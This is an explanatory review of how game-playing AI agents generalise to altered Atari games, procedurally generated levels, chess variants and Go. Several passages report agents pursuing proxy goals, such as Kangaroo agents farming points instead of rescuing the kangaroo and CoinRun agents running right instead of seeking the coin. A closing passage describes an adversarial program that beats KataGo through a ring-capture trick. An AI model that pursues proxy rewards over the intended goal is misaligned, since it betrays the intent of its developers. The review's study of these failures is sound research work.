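Blüml and colleagues tested six learning methods. DQN and PPO appeared in the Breakout experiments. C51, M-DQN and i-DQN are based on DQN, and C51 was available for only 12 of the games. IMPALA is an actor-critic method that collects experience from many copies of the game at once, and its agents used a more complex network than the standard one. Every agent had trained on 200 million frames of the normal game, about 39 days of continuous play at 60 frames per second. Each agent then played every version 30 times with no further training.

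To compare games with different scoring, they calculated the relative change in performance:

change = ( (S′ − R′) − (S − R) ) / |S − R|

S is the agent's score in the normal game and R is the score from random play. S′ and R′ are the corresponding scores in the variation. In Pong, PPO scored 18 in the normal game and −15 against the lazy opponent, while random play scored −20.6 in both versions. The change is therefore (5.6 − 38.6) / 38.6, or −85%.

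### Changes of colour

Changing only the colours could make an agent play far worse. In Boxing, PPO averaged 99 points in the normal game and −1 when its boxer was red. DQN's and IMPALA's scores also fell from above 90 to just below zero.

In River Raid, the player flies a jet along a river. A new colour scheme cut PPO's score from 16,186 to 368 and IMPALA's from 17,421 to 721. Both scores were below the 1,476 that random play achieved with the same colours.

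A colour change in Freeway did much less harm. With every car painted black, PPO still got the chicken across 25 times, compared with 31 normally.

### Changes of play

Blüml and colleagues also changed what the objects did or where they were. The table gives scores in the normal game and then in the variation, including scores for the people they recruited for comparison.

| Variation | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
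|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still after returning the ball | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Frostbite: ice floes lined up and still | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |
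| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Seaquest: no enemies | 5,916 → 268 | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |

DQN lost almost nine-tenths of its Space Invaders score after a three-pixel shift that Blüml and colleagues say people often don't notice. PPO lost less than a fifth under the same shift. In Pong, IMPALA lost only three points against the lazy opponent, so training on the normal game doesn't always make an agent depend on the opponent's paddle.

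Small details of a variation can reverse the results. Another version of Freeway also stops all the cars, but at the edge of the screen. PPO scored 39 in that version, better than in the normal game, while IMPALA scored only 11. A researcher who tried only one of these versions could have drawn the wrong conclusion about which agent copes better with stopped cars.

Blüml and colleagues compared agents with people on 15 of the games, using one variation of each. IMPALA lost more than half its performance on 10 of them. Its average across all 32 variations was still higher than that of professional game testers playing the normal games, because it started far above human level in some games and sometimes improved when the game changed. In StarGunner, a shooting game, it scored 171,169 with the mountains removed, while a tester scored 10,250 in the normal game.

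It is unclear why IMPALA did best. Blüml and colleagues mention its way of collecting data and updating the network as a possible reason, but its agents also had a different network design, and the study does not separate these factors.

### When an easier game is harder to learn

The zero scores in Kangaroo and Seaquest are weaker evidence of bad play than they appear. The intended goal in Kangaroo is to climb to the top floor and rescue a baby kangaroo from the monkeys. But punching monkeys earns more points in total, so agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and fight, as Delfosse and colleagues had noted in the Pong paper. Removing the monkeys removes the agents' main source of points, as does removing the enemies in Seaquest, where most agents earned their points by shooting.

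The first HackAtari paper offers a useful check, since Delfosse and colleagues also trained new PPO agents directly on the variations, for 10 million frames:

| Variation | Original agent, normal game | Original agent, variation | New agent, trained on the variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: lazy opponent | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 |
| Boxing: only one arm can punch | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 |
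| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 |
| Donkey Kong: no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 |

In Pong, Ms. Pac-Man and Boxing, the new agents did about as well as the original agents had in the normal game. PPO could therefore learn to play the variations well, and the original agents failed on them because what they had learned did not transfer.

Kangaroo without hazards is trivial for a person who knows the goal, but a PPO agent trained from scratch never finds the reward at the top. Simplifying a game for people can make it harder for an agent that learns by trial and error.

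Scoring can also change along with the picture. In Asterix, the player collects objects as the comic-book hero, and one variation replaces him with the larger Obelix. Random play scored 219 points before the swap and 2,063 after it, so the objects are probably worth far more in the Obelix version. People's scores rose from 1,358 to 20,384, an improvement of about 1,500% by the formula above. That formula subtracts the random score but does not adjust for the value of a point. Dividing the new scores by 9.4, the factor by which the random score rose, would reduce people's improvement to about 60% and increase PPO's loss from 58% to more than 90%.

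### Fifteen minutes with an altered game

Blüml and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. Each person practised one of the 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, then played a variation for 15. They received £7, plus up to £3 for high scores. According to the appendix, 160 people finished and 128 remained after the researchers excluded some, for example because they had stopped playing or had technical problems. The main text gives the number remaining as 128 in one place and 134 in another. Both figures work out to only about eight or nine people per game.

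People improved on 13 of the 15 games. They did clearly worse in the new Ms. Pac-Man maze and slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the variation adds police cars that chase the player but also makes each robbery worth more. The pixel agents' scores fell much more in both games, and all five agents tested scored zero in Bank Heist.

Everyone played the variation last, so practice could explain part of the improvement. A group that played the normal game twice would have shown how much. Blüml and colleagues suspect that tiredness lowered scores in Ms. Pac-Man, where most people were already doing worse before the maze changed.

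The human players were also beginners, which makes large relative gains easier. In Pong, they improved by three points, from −15 to −12, but the formula turns this into a gain of about 55% because they had started close to random play. An agent that already wins almost every point has little room to improve. Blüml and colleagues acknowledge that the measure compares changes in performance, not skill. Even after a large drop, the agents sometimes stayed far ahead of people. In Breakout with a red paddle and ball, for instance, IMPALA scored 76, while people scored 10.

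### What people knew before they started

The comparison is also unequal because people began with knowledge the agents lacked. Someone who has never played Freeway still knows that a stationary car won't run anyone over, but an agent has only seen cars in the game, where they always move. The agents had far more practice, but all of it was on a single version, so it gave them no information about what might change.

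The study widened this difference by giving people instructions, while the agents received only the screen. The sample page for Freeway explains the goal, scoring and controls, then states the modification: "All cars are stopped." In Kangaroo, knowing the goal could easily explain most of the difference, because a person can head for the baby kangaroo even if they have never earned a point for reaching it.

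Blüml and colleagues accept that people bring prior knowledge to the games. They argue that people adapt because they have structured models of objects, physical causes and other people's intentions, and that researchers should build similar assumptions into agents. They also avoided professional players, whose general skill at video games might have let them handle any variation. But they did not try to remove prior knowledge, for example by replacing the cars with meaningless shapes or withholding the instructions, so the study can't show how much of the human advantage comes from that knowledge.

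The title's claim about "Human Intelligence" is therefore broader than the evidence, though a footnote narrows the term to adapting to simplified tasks. The study is good evidence that agents trained on one version of a game often depend on details of that version that people don't need. It is much weaker evidence on whether people learn better than agents from the same experience, because the two groups had different experience.

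### Agents that receive a list of objects

If people adapt because they think in terms of objects, giving an agent the objects directly might help it adapt too. Blüml and colleagues tested SCoBots and a second kind of agent, which feeds the object list into an ordinary neural network. Turning the boxer red changed neither agent's score, which stayed at 51 for SCoBots and 87 for the other agent.

Changing the picture was almost certain not to affect the agent, because a program reads the objects from the game's memory. In practice, an agent might need a vision system to find the objects, and that system could fail on new colours. In the earlier Pong paper, Delfosse and colleagues simulated an imperfect detector by hiding 5% of objects and adding errors of a few pixels to their positions. Agents that used a neural network learned about as well as before in every game except Kangaroo. However,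 random errors during training are a milder problem than a detector that stops recognising the player altogether.

Changes of play still caused large losses:

| Variation | SCoBots | Neural network with an object list |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 30 → 41 | 31 → 0 |
| Frostbite: ice floes lined up and still | 1,931 → 70 | 2,821 → 60 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 3,620 → 90 | 4,583 → 210 |

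SCoBots had the smallest overall loss of any agent in the study, about 20%, and lost less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games. But they were weak at some of the normal games, scoring 21 in Breakout compared with 391 for PPO.

An object list removes irrelevant differences in appearance, but it keeps every regularity in how the objects behave. SCoBots, for example, learned the Pong shortcut from the list itself. A list can also omit something essential. Delfosse and colleagues note that their object descriptions don't yet cover mazes, which may help explain the collapse in Ms. Pac-Man. If the walls are not on the list, the agent can only learn where they are from experience of one particular maze.

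Simplifying the picture sometimes helped with changes in gameplay as well. Blüml and colleagues gave PPO agents the same kind of masked images they had used in Breakout, with the background removed. These agents scored 12 against the lazy Pong opponent, compared with −15 for ordinary PPO. The opponent's paddle was still in the image, so the agents could have used the shortcut. Perhaps the ball was easier to follow without the background. The agents had also trained for only 40 million frames, so the difference may not come from the images alone.

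### Rewriting the games in 2026

In a follow-up, *JAXtari*, largely the same group (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rewrote more than 45 Atari games so that researchers can change the rules and graphics directly instead of editing the game's memory. In Kangaroo, for example, they can move the ladders, whose positions the original game does not keep in its working memory.

The researchers trained PPO agents on 15 of the normal games and tested them on modified versions. Performance fell in most cases, including some where only the objects looked different or the game had become simpler. This extends the earlier finding to more kinds of change, but the study had no human participants, so it does not address the unequal comparison with humans.

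Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that some modifications change the goal, the difficulty or the best strategy, which makes a drop in score ambiguous. They recommend reporting changes of appearance, movement and reward separately, and keeping simplifications apart from harder versions. By that standard, results for the red boxer and the missing monkeys should not be averaged together.

The paper also proposes using the new games to vary the graphics and rules at random during training, so that an agent can't depend on one fixed version, but it does not claim to have tested this remedy. The approach is practical because the games run fast, on the same graphics processor as the agent. Training a pixel agent for 100 million steps, or 400 million frames, took an average of 32 minutes.

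## CoinRun, Procgen and training on many levels

Delfosse and colleagues propose varying the game during training as a remedy. Other researchers had been studying this approach since at least 2018, using games that never run out of new levels. These games rely on procedural generation, in which a program builds each level from a set of rules and a random number called a seed. The same seed always produces the same level, so researchers can train an agent on exactly 500 levels, for example, and test it on levels it has never played.

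### Success on unseen levels

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built a platform game called CoinRun to measure how well agents perform on new levels. The player starts at the far left, avoids obstacles, and collects a single coin at the far right, the only reward. Every agent trained for 256 million steps with PPO, but the number of training levels ranged from 100 to unlimited. The table shows how often the agents reached the coin.

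| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, unseen levels | Larger network, training levels | Larger network, unseen levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 67% | 99% | 67% |
| 500 | 98% | 71% | 99% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 73% | 98% | 85% |
| 4,000 | 90% | 78% | 98% | 96% |
| 16,000 | 89% | 88% | 98% | 98% |
| Unlimited | 91% | 90% | 98% | 98% |

The small network is the three-layer design common in Atari research, and the larger one is a deeper design introduced with IMPALA.

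With 100 training levels, both networks succeeded almost every time on the levels they had practised but failed on a third of the new ones. Agents with an unlimited supply of levels played about two million in the same number of steps, so each of the 100 levels probably came up around 20,000 times, which is plenty of practice for memorising it. The larger network was no better than the smaller one here, and outperformed it only when trained on more levels.

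The unseen levels came from the same generator as the training levels, so they did not test out-of-distribution generalisation. The agents failed because they had trained on too few levels to generalise even to others of the same kind. The number of levels needed also depends on the game. In a maze game that Cobbe and colleagues built for comparison, the larger network with added memory solved 87% of new mazes after training on 16,000, and needed 64,000 to reach 98%.

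Researchers also trained agents on just 500 CoinRun levels and tested several ways to improve their success on unseen levels. Data augmentation, which here meant covering parts of the screen with randomly coloured rectangles, helped, and so did penalising large weights. Combining these methods with a third, batch normalisation, was only slightly better than using one alone, which suggests that they address much the same problem. Making the agent's actions more random during training helped more than any of these methods, perhaps because it forces the agent to deal with situations it would not otherwise reach. Random actions at the start of each game had similarly helped agents in Amidar.

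Cobbe and colleagues compare their augmentation to domain randomisation, a method from robotics that randomly varies a simulated world during training, for example by changing its colours or lighting. The hope is that a system that can handle all these variations will also handle the real world. One example is the varied board borders that helped ChessSight locate the corners of real boards.

### Sixteen games and a fixed sequence of levels

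Procgen extended this approach to 16 games, including a new version of CoinRun. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) describes generators that vary the layout, backgrounds, artwork, and where and when enemies appear. Agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels before they did about as well on new levels as on familiar ones.

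In one experiment, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents the way people usually train them on Atari games. The agents always started on the same level and moved to the next one in a fixed order each time they succeeded. They became competent at the early levels in most of the games, although they rarely got past the twentieth. When the researchers put the levels in random order, performance collapsed, and they concluded that the agents had learned "almost nothing" about the levels in general. A rising training score on a fixed sequence can therefore be very misleading.

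"Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning" tested larger networks by doubling and quadrupling the number of channels in each layer, which gives roughly 4 and 16 times as many weights. The larger networks learned faster and did better on unseen levels. The small network that researchers often use for Atari almost completely failed to learn on Procgen, so some of the weakness of Atari agents could come from the size of their networks.

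### Scoreboards and moving clouds

An agent trained on too few levels can also learn to depend on parts of the screen that are irrelevant to playing well. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 47 levels of the platform game Sonic the Hedgehog, where the reward came from moving right. Importance maps highlighted the timer, scoreboard, clouds and background textures, all of which change predictably as the character advances through a familiar level.

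As the Pong experiments showed, such maps can be a poor guide to how an agent uses what they highlight. Song and colleagues therefore trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard. It reached the same training reward of 5,000 as an agent that saw the whole screen, so it could play the training levels without seeing the character or any obstacle. Covering the scoreboard during ordinary training raised the average reward on 11 unseen levels from 1,052 to 1,141 with the small network, and from 1,130 to 1,250 with the larger one. These gains are only about 10%, so the scoreboard was at most a small part of the problem.

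A simplified version of their mathematical model shows why more levels should help. Suppose the right action is a number s, and the screen shows s itself along with a background cue equal to c·s, where c differs between levels. The agent calculates its action as

a = k₁·s + k₂·(c·s)

and training sets the weights k₁ and k₂. On a single level with c = 1, every pair of weights with k₁ + k₂ = 1 gives perfect play, including k₁ = 0 and k₂ = 1, which relies entirely on the background. Adding a level with c = −1 also requires k₁ − k₂ = 1. The only solution is then k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 0, which ignores the background.

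Song and colleagues prove for a simple case of their model that standard training, started from random weights, leaves some weight on the irrelevant inputs. In their experiments, the resulting loss on new levels grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant inputs. A busy background should therefore do more harm than a plain one. Extra levels can separate the two cues only if the relationship between them varies. If c = 1 in every level, the agent can rely on the background as much after training on a million levels as after training on one.

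### The coin that moved

CoinRun has a cue of this kind, because the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels, then tested them on levels where the coin was placed at random. The agents still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

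Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one it was rewarded for. The CoinRun agent could still play well but behaved as if its goal were to move right, whereas the Breakout agent lost the ability to play at all when a rectangle appeared on the background.

The success rate hides much of this failure, because an agent running right will often hit the coin by accident. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in the same way collected 59.13% of the moved coins. A baseline agent collected 55.50%, and the small difference could just reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. Someone who saw only the 59% might conclude that the agent was looking for coins and sometimes failing to find them.

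The agent may have run right because it had learned to go to the end wall, where the coin had always been. To check, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent ran straight through all 114 times it reached the wall, which suggests it had learned to move right rather than to reach the wall. The part of the network that estimates future reward had learned a different substitute for the coin. Its estimate peaked just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference.

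### Why 100,000 levels did not help

The training levels had different layouts, obstacles and backgrounds, so memorising them would not have worked. This variety taught the agent to handle almost any obstacle. But "reach the coin" and "keep moving right" earned the same reward in all 100,000 levels. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn whichever rule is easier, and moving right doesn't require recognising a coin.

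In *Rotation, Translation, and Cropping for Zero-Shot Generalization*, Ye, Khalifa and colleagues (2020) found the same weakness in an even simpler game. The player starts in the centre of an empty room, picks up a key and goes to a door. The agents trained on 1,190 levels in which the key and door were always on the left. They won all of these levels but none of those with the key and door on the right.

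When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels, the agents became much more likely to go for it in the test levels, and a higher share helped further. An agent that ran right had little extra reward to gain by going for the coin instead. If it still collected about 59% of moved coins, it missed the coin in only 0.02 × 0.41 = 0.8% of its training levels. But a small difference in reward can be enough when the two behaviours otherwise earn the same, and the agent had 200 million steps in which to learn from it.

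*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread evenly over the last 20% of each training level, which was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere in a level. Training in a maze game required more variety. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it later ran to that corner wherever the cheese was. Spreading the cheese over a small area near the corner helped, but the mouse kept relying on location until the area was quite large.

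Another maze test changed the goal's appearance instead of its position. An agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line had to choose between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned to follow colour rather than shape. Neither choice is clearly wrong, because following either colour or shape would have earned the same reward in training. A developer who wanted the agent to find lines of any colour would have had to include lines of other colours in training.

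Changing what the agent sees can sometimes make up for a lack of variety in training. Ye and colleagues rotated the screen so that the character always faced upwards, so "left" no longer referred to a fixed direction. The agents then won 70.5% of the games with the key and door on the right. This worked well only after they replaced the character with a plain square. In earlier trials, the agent had used details of the rotated figure to work out which way was left and gone back to its old habit.

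### Agents trained on hundreds of games

Researchers have since moved from training on many levels of one game to training on many games. *Game-TARS* (2025), from the Chinese company ByteDance, describes a vision-language model trained to play with an ordinary keyboard and mouse. Its training data covered more than 500 games and included over 20,000 hours of play, much of it recorded from people who described their thinking aloud. Because the controls are the same in every game, the model can learn from all of them together.

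The ByteDance team tested it on four browser games that were not in its training data. It beat people new to the games in two of them, a jumping game and a flying game. For each game, the comparison used the best score among at least four players and the model's best score from at least five attempts. The games paused while the model chose its next move, so the test did not measure how well it would keep up in real time.

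Training on other games also improved the model's play in Minecraft, a game about exploring and building. Adding 200 billion tokens of data from other games raised its success rate from 42% to 65%. Adding general image data and examples of other computer tasks raised it to 72%. This is good evidence that skills carry over between games, although the model also received far more data in total, so variety may not explain all of the improvement.

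Because recorded human play is expensive, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Game Generation to Game Playing*, trained a vision-language model on scripted play in games written by an AI coding agent. For each skill, such as shooting or dodging, the agent wrote a game and a scripted player with access to the exact position of everything in it. The model learned to copy the scripted player's actions from the screen alone. Domain randomisation varied the games' scenery, lighting, characters, camera and speed of play.

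Many of the tasks come in pairs that share a scene but have different instructions. In one pair, the player has to shoot all the red targets in one task and all the blue ones in the other. A model that ignored the instruction would get one of the two wrong. CoinRun's levels lacked this kind of variety, which separates the intended goal from other features of the scene.

The model, Script2Play, was trained on 150 hours of play in Minecraft and 41 Roblox games. Liu and colleagues tested it on five games made with Unreal Engine 5, which was not part of its game training. It averaged 0.640 out of 1, compared with 0.473 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the best commercial model tested. The scores for individual games are rough because there were only five attempts per game.

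They also trained versions on different combinations of three skills, using only the Roblox games. Each test game below mainly requires one of these skills.

| Skills in the training games | Monster Shoot (combat) | Obstacle Run (running and jumping) | Last Stand (dodging) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combat | 0.722 | 0.066 | 0.108 |
| Running and jumping | 0.000 | 0.215 | 0.139 |
| Dodging | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.744 |
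| Combat, running and jumping | 0.985 | 0.370 | 0.118 |
| Combat and dodging | 0.991 | 0.014 | 0.812 |
| Running, jumping and dodging | 0.000 | 0.233 | 0.427 |
| All three | 0.969 | 0.288 | 0.428 |
| Random play | 0.008 | 0.000 | 0.088 |

Skills carried over to a new game engine with different graphics, but models without combat training scored zero at combat. Adding running and jumping to training on combat and dodging cut the Last Stand score from 0.812 to 0.428, because the models kept moving forward and fell.

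Liu and colleagues did not train a version without the randomised appearance, so how much it contributed is unclear. They also kept the image-processing part of the model fixed during training, so its ability to recognise a monster in an unfamiliar style may come from the ordinary images it learned from earlier. A separate, larger model trained only on 27 hours of Minecraft averaged 0.028 on the same five games, far below 0.640, but the two models differed in more than the variety of games they were trained on.

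### Thousands of unfamiliar games

Measuring how widely these skills transfer requires many test games. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark for Interactive Visual Intelligence*, Varghese, Vettoruzzo and colleagues (2026) assembled PlaySuite, a set of 5,734 games by independent developers. They tested 14 openly available models on it with no further training. The models received only the screen, the title and any instructions from the developer.

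Another AI model watched a video of each attempt and rated the progress from 0 (none) to 4 (game completed). A rating of 2, for partial progress, required only raising the score or reaching a new area. Without a record of its earlier moves, the best model reached a 2 in 19.5% of the games from itch.io and 37.0% of a smaller group from the PyWeek programming contest. Giving the models their previous few moves helped some of them but lowered the average. The ratings are somewhat rough. Although 90.4% were within one point of a human's rating, one point can separate partial progress from almost none.

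The failures began at different stages. In one platform game, a model correctly located a spike and an enemy but placed a coin on the wrong side of the screen. It then kept pressing "d" to move, although the key had no effect and the instructions were to use the arrow keys. Only the misplaced coin was a failure of vision. An unfamiliar game differs from the training data in its look, controls, rules and goal at once, so PlaySuite can't show how much a new look alone lowers performance.

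PlaySuite also shows that small collections of games can be unreliable for choosing between models. Varghese and colleagues repeatedly drew 50 games at random from the itch.io group and ranked the models using each sample. The model that led on the full group came first in only 49% of samples. Most comparisons in this area use far fewer than 50 games.

### The newest frontier models

The PlaySuite results are weak evidence about the strongest current models, because Varghese and colleagues tested only open models that had at most about 30 billion weights and gave short answers. The best commercial models do much better on some other tests. In Liu and colleagues' Minecraft tasks, Gemini 4 Argon succeeded 82.7% of the time and GPT-6.1 Sol 74.3%, compared with 69.6% for Script2Play and 64.5% for Game-TARS. But Minecraft is one of the most widely documented games, so these models had probably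 already learned a lot about it.

ARC-AGI-3, a collection of puzzle games released in March 2026, is a better test of unfamiliar games because it gives the player no rules and no stated goal. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7%, at a cost of $26,000. ARC Prize used its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the game and determines what it can remember between moves. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the same model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness.

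Memory seems to explain much of this difference. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol. The two settings let the model keep its earlier reasoning and compress a long history instead of losing it. With them on, it solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. Its weights had not changed, so the earlier failure can't have come from an inability to understand the game's graphics.

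Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 by December 2026, using an adapter from its developer. Tufa Labs won a separate competition for open-source systems that can run offline, with a score of 72.56%. The best current models can therefore work out the rules of a new puzzle game as they play, without the thousands of practice levels that CoinRun agents needed. ARC-AGI-3 mainly tests planning, memory and exploration, so these results don't show whether the models can handle fast action games with unfamiliar graphics.

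## Unfamiliar positions in familiar notation: Fischer random chess and Go

Some chess and Go programs that receive the position as symbols play much worse in positions unlike those they trained on. These programs don't process images, so the failures must come from how they evaluate positions and choose moves.

### A shuffled back row

Fischer random chess, also called Chess960, uses the ordinary pieces but starts with each back row in a random order. The bishops must stand on squares of opposite colours, the king must stand between the rooks, and Black's row mirrors White's. There are 4 × 4 = 16 ways to place the bishops, then 6 squares for the queen and 10 ways to place the knights on the remaining five squares. The king and rooks can fill the last three squares in only one way, so there are 16 × 6 × 10 = 960 starting positions, including the ordinary one.

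Shuffling the starting pieces makes memorised openings almost useless. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues used this to test networks that play without search, in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). They took 530 million positions from games on Lichess and had Stockfish score every legal move in each, which gave 15.3 billion examples. A transformer, the type of network behind large language models, learned to predict these scores from the position in FEN and a candidate move. To play, a program runs the network on every legal move and picks the one with the best predicted score, without examining the opponent's replies.

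The largest version, with 270 million weights, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against people in blitz, a fast form of chess. The smallest, with 9 million, was rated 2054 in blitz against other programs, or bots. In Fischer random chess, also against bots, its rating was only 1539. Under the standard Elo formula, a player rated D points below an opponent can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

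points per game. For D = 515, that is about 0.05, or one point in 20 games. The comparison is only rough, because Lichess rates Fischer random separately from ordinary blitz.

Familiar openings probably account for part of the drop. In a test on ordinary games, Ruoss and colleagues found that 14.7% of the positions also appeared in the training data, mostly from the first few moves. A Fischer random game usually starts from a position that is not in the training data. They tested only the smallest network on this variant, so the drop might have been smaller with a larger one.

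### Legal moves in very strange positions

A network could play badly in unfamiliar positions because it has not learned the rules, or because it has learned the rules but not how to choose good moves. To distinguish these causes, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár trained a network with 270 million weights to predict Stockfish's best move (*Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, 2025). The network could propose any of 1,968 moves, legal or not.

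The researchers first removed the training positions in which a promoted pawn had given a player an unusual set of pieces, such as three queens or two bishops on squares of the same colour (less than 0.5% of the total). They then tested the network on such positions and on some even stranger ones.

| Test positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
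| Ordinary positions from games | 100% | 56.3% |
| Puzzles with unusual sets of pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Game positions with two bishops on one colour | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Fischer random starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Invented positions with up to 15 white knights | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network had clearly learned a lot about how the pieces move that it could apply in unfamiliar positions. It made only four illegal moves in 1,000 unusual puzzles, and all four moved a pinned piece, which must keep shielding its king. It handled pins correctly in the other 338 puzzles that had one.

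Its agreement with Stockfish is harder to interpret. A puzzle normally has one good move, whereas a starting position has several that are about equally good, so choosing a different one may do no harm. The network's first move varied little, which is a better sign of trouble. It moved a pawn to d4 or c4 in 72% of the Fischer random starting positions, while Stockfish chose one of these moves in 28%. The network seems to have kept playing common first moves from ordinary chess even when the pieces behind the pawns had changed.

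### Different opponents, different conclusions

Mészáros and colleagues also entered their network in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish. In ordinary chess it scored 61% and came third of six. In Fischer random it scored 36% and came fifth, a drop of about 200 rating points relative to the same opponents. The test was fairly mild, because a full-strength Stockfish chose the first ten moves for both sides.

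Illegal moves could explain some of this drop, especially if a single illegal move lost the game. They made up 0.08% of the network's moves in ordinary chess and 0.64% in Fischer random. If such errors are independent, the chance of making at least one in 40 moves rises from about 3% to 23%.

On Lichess, however, the network's ratings were almost the same, at 1550 in bullet (a form of chess faster than blitz) and 1571 in Fischer random. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that this is because people also rely on memorised openings and patterns. A rating measures strength relative to other players, so a player who gets worse by as much as everyone else keeps the same rating. Stockfish searches in the same way in both games, so its play weakens less in Fischer random.

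This explanation is plausible, but the network also played people in 57% of its Fischer random games and only 14% of its bullet games. The larger share of human opponents could hide a real loss of strength, since the largest network that Ruoss and colleagues trained was rated 2895 when it played only people and 2299 when it played almost entirely against bots.

The opponents' average rating was also much higher in Fischer random (2041) than in bullet (1572), but this doesn't show that the network played Fischer random better. It won 23% of its Fischer random games and drew 14%, for a score of 30%. If every opponent had been rated 2041, that score would indicate a strength of about 1890, far above the network's actual rating of 1571. The opponents' ratings were probably spread widely, with some players far too strong for the network and others near its level.

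The tournament is better evidence of how much the shuffled pieces weakened the network, because the network faced the same opponents in both games. The 515-point drop that Ruoss and colleagues found is not directly comparable, since their network was much smaller and was trained on a different kind of target.

Mészáros and colleagues also tested the network on Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king. White still wins by checkmate, but Black has to capture every pawn. The network had never trained for Black's goal, yet it won 76 of 250 games as Black, compared with 31 of 250 as White. Capturing pieces usually helps in ordinary chess, so a habit of capturing may have helped the network as Black. The network still finished last against versions of Fairy-Stockfish, an engine that supports chess variants.

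### What search can correct

An engine that searches is less dependent on familiar positions because it works out the consequences of its moves from the rules. Let v(s) be its estimate of how good position s is for the player to move. The value of a position after looking d moves ahead is then

V₀(s) = v(s),  V_d(s) = the maximum of −V_{d−1}(s′) over all legal moves

where s′ is the position after the move. The minus sign is there because a position that is good for the opponent is bad for the player who allowed it. Wherever the game ends within the search, the rules give the exact result and v is not needed.

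Shuffling the back row may make v less accurate, but it doesn't affect how the engine generates legal moves or detects checkmate. An engine that searches four moves ahead can still find a forced mate within that range, even if it evaluates all other positions poorly.

However, search does not remove errors in v. If every estimate is within ε of the true value, the final value is too, but it isn't guaranteed to be any more accurate. An error that shifts every estimate by the same amount cancels out when the engine compares moves, but one that affects only some lines of play can make a bad move look best.

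Ruoss and colleagues measured how much search helps in ordinary chess. In their tournament, AlphaZero was rated 1992 when it used only its network's position estimates and 2470 with 400 search steps per move. Leela Chess Zero rose from 2418 to 2858. They did not repeat this comparison in Fischer random, so their results don't show how much search would reduce the loss there.

The learned evaluation still determines how the engine scores long-term features, such as whether a king will be safe 20 moves later. Stockfish now trains its networks on more than 100 billion positions with evaluations from Leela, so they can learn Leela's mistakes as well as its knowledge. In programs like AlphaZero, the network also guides the search towards moves it rates highly, so the program may hardly examine a good move that the network rates poorly.

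### KataGo and the encircled ring

The most serious known failure of a strong searching program in unfamiliar positions comes from Go. Players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid of points. The liberties of a connected group of stones are the empty points next to it, and the opponent captures the group by filling the last one. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did, and plays far better than any human professional under normal conditions.

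Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, called an adversary, to beat a fixed version of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position to help predict KataGo's moves, but in the game it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, and a simple restriction on passing stopped this attack completely. A new adversary, trained against the protected version, found a much more lasting weakness. It gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

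The adversary won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search. With 4,096 visits per move (a visit is one step of the search), KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but it lost 97.3% of the games. It still lost 82% at a million visits and 72% at ten million, although these last two figures come from only 50 games each. Ten million visits can take more than an hour per move on an expensive home computer.

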